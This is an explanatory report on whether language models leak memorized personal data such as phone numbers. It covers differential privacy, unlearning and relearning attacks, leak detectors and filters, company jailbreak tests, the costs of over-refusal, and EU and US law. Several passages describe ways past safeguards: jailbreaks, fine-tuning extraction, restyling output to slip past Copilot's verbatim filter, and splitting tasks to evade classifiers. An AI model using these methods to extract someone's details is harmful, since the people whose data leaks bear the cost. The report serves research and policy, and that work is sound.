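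The protection weakens quickly for someone who appears in several sequences, because the limit applies to each sequence separately and the factors multiply, giving e²ᵏ for k sequences. The table shows the effect for the same four digits.

| Sequences containing the number | Highest chance of a correct guess that the guarantee permits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07% |
| 2 | 0.55% |
| 3 | 4% |
| 4 | 30% |
| 5 or more | no limit |

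These are worst cases, and the real chance is probably much lower. But for someone whose number appears on fifty directory sites, the guarantee is too weak to be useful. To offer a guarantee per person, Google would have to group all the text about each individual, which is hard because many people on the web share names.

A single web page can count more than once under the guarantee, because each copy counts separately. Google included some documents in the training mixture up to seven times, though for most sources it was fewer than three. A long document may also span several sequences.

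Sinha and colleagues ran the usual 50-token continuation test for memorization on about a million passages from the training data. They also counted continuations that differed from the original by up to 10%. They found memorized passages in every earlier Gemma model they tested but none in VaultGemma. They would probably have found at least one if VaultGemma's memorization rate were above roughly three in a million.

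The test didn't use a jailbreak, but VaultGemma came straight from pre-training, so trained refusals can't explain the result. The more important limitation is that a 50-token test can't detect a memorized phone number. For someone like Tarrowby, the mathematical guarantee is more reassuring than the test.

Training with differential privacy made VaultGemma much less capable. The table compares it with Gemma 3, a model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and with the largest GPT-2 model, from 2019.

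| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

The drop is steepest on general knowledge, probably because the noise added in training makes it harder for the model to learn anything that appears on only a few pages, whether a phone number or a piece of trivia. Some of the gap may instead come from VaultGemma's use of the older Gemma 2 design and data.

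Lower factual accuracy matters for privacy too. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured what share of the factual claims each model wrote were correct. On AI topics, VaultGemma averaged 43.2% and Gemma 3 averaged 51.9%. On science, the figures were 39.5% and 50.4%. A jailbroken model trained with differential privacy would be very unlikely to recall Tarrowby's number, but it could still invent one that belongs to a stranger.

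Applying differential privacy only during fine-tuning would take less compute, but it protects only the fine-tuning data. Sinha and colleagues warn that calling such a model private creates a false sense of security, because the model may already have memorized personal information during pre-training.

### Making a trained model forget

If Tarrowby asks a company to remove her number from an existing model, the surest method is to retrain the model without it, but that is too expensive for every request. Unlearning instead changes the finished model so that it behaves as if it had not been trained on her number. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) explains that most methods fine-tune the model on the data it should forget. Gradient ascent, for example, reverses ordinary training to make the number less probable. Developers also try to preserve the rest of the model's knowledge. A related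 approach, model editing, changes selected weights to alter a particular fact.

In practice, unlearning often seems to hide information much as alignment training does, although in theory it doesn't depend on the model refusing requests. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, concludes that gradient-ascent methods often suppress knowledge without removing it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* cites several studies in which models gave out supposedly forgotten information after researchers reworded or translated the question or added a jailbreak prompt.

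Further training can also bring the information back. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model with three methods for removing hazardous biology knowledge. After 200 fine-tuning steps (1,600 examples), the model regained nearly all of its performance on the biology test. The paper's own method, K-FADE, was the most resistant when the fine-tuning data was ordinary Wikipedia articles, but it also failed when the data was about related subjects.

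*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) finds that existing unlearning methods mainly change the directions in which a model's internal states vary most, and that further training easily reverses those changes. Its own method changes the directions with little variation instead, and less of the forgotten knowledge came back in its tests.

Other new unlearning methods also improve on earlier ones without solving the problem. *BLADE* (2026) scored 0.970 out of 1 in one test on questions about invented authors, compared with 0.828 for the next-best method, but it also did worse after the researchers trained the model on the forgotten answers again. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) resisted such training better than several older methods, but not as well as a model retrained without the data.

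The results of these last two tests need careful interpretation. A model fine-tuned on the answers it was supposed to forget can learn them from the new data, as any model could. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) makes this objection and finds that the results also depend on how closely the format of the new training data matches that used for unlearning. *SoK* describes a more extreme case, in which an attack on a model's internal inputs can produce knowledge the model never had. The comparison with a retrained model in *De-attribute to Forget* is more informative, because if the unlearned model learns the answers faster than one that never saw them, some trace of them probably remained.

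Researchers could easily design a fairer test for phone numbers by fine-tuning the model on other people's numbers, which reveal nothing about Tarrowby's, and checking whether it then produces hers. *The Janus Interface* recovered some partly forgotten social security numbers this way, but the model had lost them through ordinary forgetting rather than deliberate erasure. The newer tests above used biology questions and invented authors. Arbitrary digits may be easier to erase than a whole field of knowledge, since the model stores fewer connections to them.

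*SoK* notes another side effect of unlearning, which is that a model asked about something it has unlearned usually makes up an answer instead of responding "I don't know". If a model unlearned Tarrowby's phone number, Tarrowby would stop getting the calls, but the model might make up a number that belongs to someone else, who would get them instead.

### Checks outside the model

A program that only searches replies for strings in the right format produces many false alarms. Hsu and Berlin built a more selective detector, a small model that first detects whether a text contains a given kind of identifier and then locates it. They tuned it and three larger detectors to flag few of 100,000 real chatbot conversations that contained nothing relevant. At that setting, the small model found the largest share of identifiers in 11 of 14 comparisons using Hsu and Berlin's own labels, and in 9 of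 14 using the benchmarks' original labels. It also uses little enough compute to run on all traffic, so a slower system only has to process the texts it flags.

When leaks are rare, false alarms are a serious problem even for a good detector. Suppose one reply in 10,000 reveals a private person's details, and a detector catches 95% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless replies. Out of 10,000 replies, it would flag about 100 harmless ones and, on average, about one real leak. If a company blocked every flagged reply, about 99% of the blocked replies would be harmless.

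Hsu and Berlin's detector deliberately flags every identifier and leaves another program to determine which ones are private. That is the hard part, because "You can reach her on" followed by ten digits looks the same whether the number is for a press office or a private home. An attacker can also ask for the answer in an altered form, such as a code, which a detector trained on ordinary text may not recognize.

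Another check compares the output with the training data and blocks verbatim copies. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) examined such a filter in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. When the researchers asked for the code in a slightly different style, for instance with different variable names, Copilot produced memorized code that the filter no longer recognized. An exact-match filter looks for an unbroken run of identical text, which the model can break by making small changes as it reproduces a memorized passage. Copilot sometimes changed memorized code enough to pass the filter without being asked to.

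The filter has the opposite weakness with phone numbers. If it blocks only runs of 50 tokens, Tarrowby's number is too short to trigger it. If it blocks much shorter runs, it will also block common phrases that appear in the training data. A company could keep a list of private numbers to block, but it would need to know which ones to include, and the list would be valuable to thieves.

Classifiers that judge the whole conversation can be much harder to get past. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 describes tests of the model's cybersecurity safeguards, which include separate classifiers. One outside team made more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours without finding a jailbreak that worked across tasks. An automated attacker from another company got useful information for only 2 of 200 questions. The testers made some progress by splitting a task into harmless-looking pieces, but they needed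 a second model to complete the attack.

This is encouraging evidence for outside checks in general, but it covers cybersecurity, not personal information. A request for a piano tuner's phone number looks more ordinary than a request to break into a server, so it gives a classifier fewer signs of misuse to detect.

Query limits help against attacks that rely on repetition. In the earlier example, an attacker needed about 1,150 queries without a jailbreak but only 11 with one. A limit of 100 queries a day would stretch the first attack to 12 days but would not slow the second. An attacker with many accounts can also get around the limit.

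### Screening fine-tuning jobs

Some companies scan customers' fine-tuning files for harmful content, but even ordinary files can make memorized data easier to extract. When Borkar and colleagues continued to train models on more text, the models began to output addresses from earlier in the training, including some they hadn't revealed just after training on them. The researchers call this assisted memorization.

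Shared names seem to be the main trigger. The researchers found 177 such addresses, then repeated the relevant training after removing text that overlapped with the names in them. Only 10 of the addresses still came out. A file of customer records that mentions several people called Ilse might therefore make Tarrowby's address easier to extract, even if she isn't in it and the customer means no harm.

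Scanning for personal details instead of harmful content would catch some of these files, but it would also flag many legitimate ones, because businesses often train models on customer emails and support records. The attack in *The Janus Interface* needed only ten names and addresses, fewer than many ordinary support files contain.

A company can also act after fine-tuning has finished. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* proposes that the company store the change K-FADE made to the weights and apply it again before giving the customer access. This takes little compute, but it works only if the company keeps control of the weights. Another sensible step would be to run an extraction test on the fine-tuned model. Borkar and colleagues recommend that such tests cover all the data a model has ever trained on, not just the latest batch.

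### What the companies promise and test

OpenAI's public rules are meant to avoid both leaks and needless refusals. The October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) still calls OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour, includes an example in which someone asks for the home addresses, phone numbers and social security numbers of a company's employees. The assistant should decline but suggest a better way to contact the company. The Model Spec also rejects a reply in which the assistant plans to guess employees' email addresses from common formats and test which ones work, so the rule covers correct guesses as well as memorized information.

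OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than its predecessor. However, one of the card's tests uses a fixed set of jailbreak prompts that covers biology, violence and cybersecurity. A model that reliably resists those prompts may still reveal a phone number, because the request seems less dangerous.

A second test in the card is closer to what an attacker would do. An automated attacker adapts to the model's answers over several turns, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the attacker's attempts. A model that resisted 99% of independent attempts would get through 100 of them without a failure only 37% of the time.

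Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 across 16 policy areas in seven languages. Without a system prompt, the model responded safely to 94.67% of harmful requests. On claude.ai, where Anthropic adds its own system prompt, it responded safely to 99.53%. The failure rate was about eleven times as high without the system prompt, which matters for businesses that build their own products on the model. These figures exclude the additional monitoring that Anthropic uses in its live services.

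The part most relevant to personal information is a test on tracking and surveillance, in which a simulated user tries to get harmful help from the model over a long conversation. Anthropic had updated this test by the time it released Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026. Without a system prompt, the September model did worse on the test than its predecessor, Mythos 5. The score reflects whether the model behaves appropriately, so it is closer to a compliance rate than to a measure of recall accuracy.

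The card's detailed table of contents lists no test of whether the model has memorized training data. Google has published more about memorization. Borkar and colleagues note that its reports on Gemini and Gemma from 2023 and 2024 often included tests for memorized personal information, and the *VaultGemma* paper compares several generations of Gemma. But the test in that paper consists of prompting a model to continue a known passage, with no attempt to get past safeguards. A more useful test for an aligned chatbot would be to plant invented contact details in the training data, try to extract them with jailbreaks and fine-tuning, and report how many came out correctly.

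### The cost of refusing too much

A company could make leaks rarer by refusing every question about a person, but many such questions are legitimate. People need to reach their elected representatives, check a doctor's practice or hire someone to fix a roof. OpenAI's Model Spec treats refusing to give the contact details of a mayor's office as a violation, just like a leak, and does the same when the assistant declines to list local estate agents to protect the agents' privacy. Under the Spec, the assistant should also convert an alumni directory, including phone numbers, into a spreadsheet for a user who uploads it, since the user already has the information.

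On Anthropic's figures, excessive refusals are rare. In the company's test of harmless requests, Fable 5.1 refused none when run without a system prompt and 0.34% on claude.ai. But the 0.34% is an average over 16 subjects, so the rate for questions about people could be higher. The test also counts only the model's own refusals. Separate filters can add to these, and de Bourcy and colleagues warn that Privacy Filter sometimes removes the names of public bodies and places.

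A strict filter could lose Tarrowby a customer by withholding her phone number from someone who needs a piano tuned. Giving the same number to a stranger who wants to harass her would violate her privacy. A filter that checks only the chatbot's reply can't distinguish between these two requests.

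## What does the law say about data that only a jailbreak reveals?

Suppose a chatbot refuses every ordinary request for Ilse Tarrowby's phone number, but a stranger gets it with a jailbreak. If the law treats the model as containing her personal data, she may have rights over the model itself. Otherwise, her rights cover only the text the company collected about her and what the chatbot writes. European authorities have disagreed about whether a model contains personal data. The most directly relevant German court ruling concerns song lyrics.

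### Means "reasonably likely to be used"

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. To judge whether someone is identifiable, authorities consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the organisation holding the information or by anyone else, taking into account cost, time and available technology. In a 2016 case about website visitors' IP addresses, the EU's Court of Justice excluded means that the law prohibits or that would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour.

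This test fits jailbreaks a little awkwardly. A website operator has an IP address and needs the name behind it, whereas someone attacking a chatbot usually knows Tarrowby's name already and has to get the model to reveal her number. The law firm VISCHER (2024) deals with this by treating the prompt as the means of identification and asking how likely people are to enter that prompt in a particular application. People often type names into public chatbots, but they would have little reason to type Tarrowby's into a model that sorts invoices.

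The effort also depends on the jailbreak. Li and colleagues took theirs from Reddit. Nakka and colleagues needed some expertise and access to the model's internals, which anyone can download if the model is open.

### When a model counts as anonymous

In September 2024, the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, whether models trained on personal data always fall outside the definition of personal data. The EDPB concluded in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that this is not always the case. Personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's weights even if the developer never meant the model to provide it.

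The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, "intentionally or not". Authorities must assess both likelihoods case by case, taking into account all the means reasonably likely to be used.

Both likelihoods must be insignificant "for any data subject", so a low average isn't enough. If a model reliably reveals one press officer's phone number and nobody else's, it fails the test. The company could then no longer call the model anonymous, although this wouldn't show that the model had also stored Tarrowby's number.

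The Board separates measures that change what a model stores from measures that only affect its output. Developers can limit what a model stores by choosing their sources carefully, filtering out personal data before training or using differential privacy. Output measures make personal data harder to obtain through queries but may not stop someone with direct access to the model from extracting it. Trained refusals seem to be output measures, since most of the evidence suggests that they hide memorized information without removing it. A refusal that a widely shared jailbreak can defeat is therefore weak evidence of anonymity.

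An authority may expect more testing of a public model, which an unknown number of people could attack by unknown methods, than of an internal model that only a company's staff can use. But the EDPB tells authorities to consider unintended reuse or disclosure, so a company can't assume that its internal model will never leak.

The Board treats a model's resistance to known attacks as evidence about those attacks only. The divergence attack supports this caution, because gpt-3.5-turbo had seemed to reveal very little before that attack. The Board cites an early version of Nasr and colleagues' study.

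The company has to show that its measures were effective. If a regulator can't confirm this from the company's documents, it can conclude that the company has failed to meet its duty to demonstrate compliance. The regulator can therefore act without first extracting personal information from the model.

The Opinion is guidance for the authorities and doesn't decide whether any particular chatbot passes. But some published extraction rates, such as Cheng and colleagues' results for GPT-4, would be hard to call insignificant. Although many of the phone numbers Cheng's team recovered were probably work numbers, a named person's work number is still personal data under the GDPR.

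### The argument that models store no personal data

Five months before the Opinion, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) reached the opposite conclusion. The discussion paper accepts that the GDPR applies to training and to a chatbot's output, but argues that the model itself contains no personal data.

The commissioner first argues that the fragments into which a model splits text do not point to a particular person. A model splits the name "Mia Müller", for example, into fragments such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and its weights record how such fragments relate to each other in general. The Court of Justice's earlier cases involved data such as IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers, whose function is to point to a particular person or thing.

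This argument isn't convincing for memorized details. The individual letters in a text file don't identify anyone either, but the file contains personal data if someone can read a name and number from it. The answer depends on whether the model preserves the connection between the name and the number. The model in Schwarzschild and colleagues' experiment reproduced invented customers' codes, which general patterns of language can't explain. The EDPB likewise considers that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection.

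The Hamburg commissioner anticipates a comparison with encrypted files and replies that no key can restore the whole training set from a model. That is true, but Tarrowby's privacy depends on a single phone number, whether or not the rest of the recital programme can be recovered.

The commissioner also points out that plausible personal details in a model's output may match the training data by coincidence. This point is fair for email addresses but much weaker for phone numbers.

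The argument about effort is stronger. Extraction attacks take expertise, and checking the results may require the training data. The commissioner notes that the $200 Nasr and colleagues spent on queries does not cover their skill, their working time or the search for matching text. Developers also tend to fix attacks once they learn of them.

However, inventing an attack takes far more resources than copying one. Cheng and colleagues' later attack required few resources, and they could check its answers with a web search. For a private person whose number appears on one page, extraction may well take disproportionate effort, if it is possible at all. That suggests the risk to her is small, but it doesn't show that models never contain personal data.

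Finally, the commissioner suggests that bypassing a model's safeguards could be illegal in Germany, which would exclude it from the means that count. The paper cites section 202a of the criminal code, which covers unauthorised access to specially protected data, but says only that a violation can't be ruled out. If this argument were right, a jailbreak could be a crime because it accesses protected data, yet be legally irrelevant to whether the model contains any. The argument also seems hard to apply to someone running an open model on their own computer.

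The Danish authority had taken a similar view to Hamburg's in 2023, when it compared an AI model to a statistical report that contains only aggregated results. The question was still unsettled in Germany after the Opinion, and the federal data protection commissioner (BfDI) invited comments until 31 August 2025 in its *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models* (2025).

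### Erasing and correcting personal data

The two views lead to different remedies. Under the GDPR, people can ask an organisation what data it holds about them, have errors corrected and, in some circumstances, have the data erased. The Hamburg commissioner applies these rights to a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not to the model. If a chatbot gave out Tarrowby's number, its operator might comply by blocking the number in replies. The weights would stay the same, so a jailbreak that got past the block could still reveal the number. However, the commissioner tells operators to use the developer's safeguards against extraction and to add their own.

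If the model isn't anonymous, it is harder to argue that blocking the output is enough, because the operator still processes the person's data when it runs the model. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) expects companies to respect people's rights during development and deployment. These include the right to object whenever a company relies on "legitimate interest". This legal basis allows a company to use personal data without consent if it needs the data for a lawful purpose and people's interests and rights don't outweigh that purpose.

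A company does not necessarily have to retrain its model for every request. The EDPB tells authorities to choose measures that are appropriate, necessary and proportionate, and retraining a large model to remove one phone number may not be proportionate. Unlearning would take less computation, but it often leaves information in the model that further training can bring back. An authority that accepted unlearning would need to ask for tests that include jailbreaks and fine-tuning.

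Correction matters for the numbers that chatbots invent. The EDPB says personal data from a model may be "accurate or inaccurate", and its test for anonymity depends on whether any output relates to people in the training data. A made-up number next to Tarrowby's name could therefore count against the company. A study would give the same answer zero for recall accuracy, so a low score doesn't settle the legal question.

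The Spanish engineer whose number Gemini gave out as a pharmacy's contact should have a claim under either view. His complaint is about the output, so he doesn't need to prove whether the model had memorized the number, taken it from a web page or generated it by chance.

The rules are stricter for health conditions, sexual orientation and other sensitive data, which organisations may process only under limited exceptions. One exception covers information that people have clearly chosen to make public themselves. The EDPB stresses that information doesn't qualify for this exception merely because it is online. If a neighbour had written about Tarrowby's illness on a blog, a developer couldn't rely on the exception to train on the post.

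### Changes to the definition of personal data

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of its Digital Omnibus package. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the amendment would have established that data isn't necessarily personal just because someone could use it to identify an individual. The definition would have depended more on each organisation's own ability to identify people.

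A business that rents a chatbot model might then have argued that it had no means of extracting anything from the weights, even if a skilled attacker did. That argument would have been weaker once the chatbot had written Tarrowby's name and number in a reply, because anyone could identify her from those.

The Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, opposed the change. They warned in the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* statement that it would significantly narrow the concept of personal data and go beyond what the Court of Justice had decided. Member states took their side, and the position announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) on 21 October keeps the existing definition, as White reports. Negotiations on the final law can't begin until the European Parliament agrees on its own position, so the proposal could still change.

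The same package could make it easier to train on personal data. White describes the member states' text as clarifying the legal grounds for using personal data in AI and adding safeguards for sensitive data used in training. But the privacy campaign group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that the text would automatically presume a legitimate interest whenever a company uses personal data in the context of AI, even data that people entered decades ago.

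If noyb is right, Tarrowby would find it harder to argue that a developer had trained on her number unlawfully. The text refers to the existing right to object, so she could still ask the company to stop using her data. noyb thinks this reference adds no protection, because the right would apply anyway.

### What a ruling on song lyrics adds

Copyright courts have had to decide a similar question about what a model contains. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters. GEMA had used simple prompts, such as a request for the chorus of a hit, to get ChatGPT to reproduce the lyrics of nine songs (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*).

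In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the court held that the models contained copies of the lyrics and that each reproduction in a reply was another copy. The output matched the lyrics closely enough to convince the court without seeing the training data. OpenAI objected that ChatGPT only strings together likely words. According to the case summary, the court considered it irrelevant that the model stored the lyrics as probability values, because the lyrics could be retrieved.

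This directly contradicts the reasoning behind Hamburg's first argument, because if probabilities can contain a song, they should also be able to contain a phone number. But copyright law and data protection law apply different tests to the stored text, and the analogy fails in several respects.

Copyright protects creative text, and a passage of lyrics is long enough to show that the model memorized it. An email address built from someone's name doesn't show this, because the model could have guessed it. Data protection law also covers false statements about people, whereas copyright may not cover lyrics that a model has changed substantially. In the same case, the court dismissed GEMA's claim that ChatGPT had violated songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them.

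The songs were also famous, and GEMA didn't need a jailbreak. According to Meese, the court held OpenAI responsible for the replies because OpenAI controlled the process, but accepted that control could pass to a user who "provoked" the output. Someone who makes thousands of attempts to break a model's refusal fits that description much better than someone who asks for a chorus. But this would shift responsibility only for the reply, because the court treated the copy inside the model as a separate infringement, which a user's prompt doesn't cause.

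The ruling isn't final, as OpenAI's appeal was still pending at the end of July 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026). MLex expects the appeal to depend on whether memorization counts as reproduction (*OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization' question*). On 31 July 2026, the Munich court also ruled largely in GEMA's favour against the AI music company Suno, but that decision wasn't final either.

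The British case *Getty Images v Stability AI*, from the same month as the OpenAI ruling, gives less guidance on memorization. According to Grünecker's *AI and Copyright Law*, Getty, a picture agency, apparently could not show that Stability AI's model produced nearly identical copies, and it withdrew its claim about training.

### Who answers for the disclosure

A jailbreak that reveals Tarrowby's number may involve one company that trained the model, another that runs the chatbot, and a stranger who wrote the jailbreak.

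The Hamburg commissioner holds only the developer responsible for unlawful training. A business that uses the model is responsible for its own chatbot's inputs and outputs, but the developer's violation doesn't make the business's use of the model unlawful.

The EDPB asks more of that business if the model still contains personal data. The business should check where the training data came from and whether an authority or court has found a violation, and do so more thoroughly if its own use of the model carries greater risks. Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* points out that such checks would take a lot of effort. They would be particularly difficult for a small business, since developers rarely publish their training data.

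A developer that unlawfully trained a model on personal data can limit the consequences by making the model anonymous afterwards. If the developer can demonstrate that running the model no longer involves personal data, the EDPB considers that the GDPR doesn't apply to that use and that the earlier violation shouldn't affect it. This gives companies a strong reason to claim that their models are anonymous. It also makes jailbreak research legally important, because one successful extraction from the weights could undermine that claim.

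The stranger's bad intentions don't excuse the company under the Opinion, because the test covers data that people obtain deliberately as well as by accident. The stranger may also be breaking the law, especially if they publish the number or use it to harass her.

### Public information in the United States

The United States has no single equivalent of the GDPR, and state privacy laws often exempt publicly available information. California's Consumer Privacy Act, for example, excludes government records and information that a business reasonably believes a person has made available to the general public. Tarrowby printed her number on a programme to attract customers, so the number would probably be exempt. The GDPR has no such general exemption.

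For information that isn't exempt, California's law is closer to the EDPB's position than to Hamburg's. An amendment that took effect in 2025 specifies that personal information can exist in AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". The wording doesn't settle whether a system counts as capable if it outputs the information only after a jailbreak.

### Terms of service and researchers

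Companies' contracts can forbid the tests that would show what their models have memorized. OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024 banned automated extraction of data and attempts to bypass its safety measures, with no general exception for research. A researcher who breaks such terms could lose their account or face a civil claim.

Breaking a contract isn't necessarily a crime. In 2022, the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law for their research. That policy applies only to prosecutors, so a company can still sue. It also doesn't protect researchers in other countries, such as Germany, where the Hamburg commissioner raised the possibility that extraction attacks are illegal.

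The commissioner's argument also creates a problem for regulators, because the EDPB wants them to consider how well companies have tested their models against extraction. A company can authorise such tests, but it then chooses who runs them. Outside researchers found the divergence flaw in ChatGPT and reported it to OpenAI.
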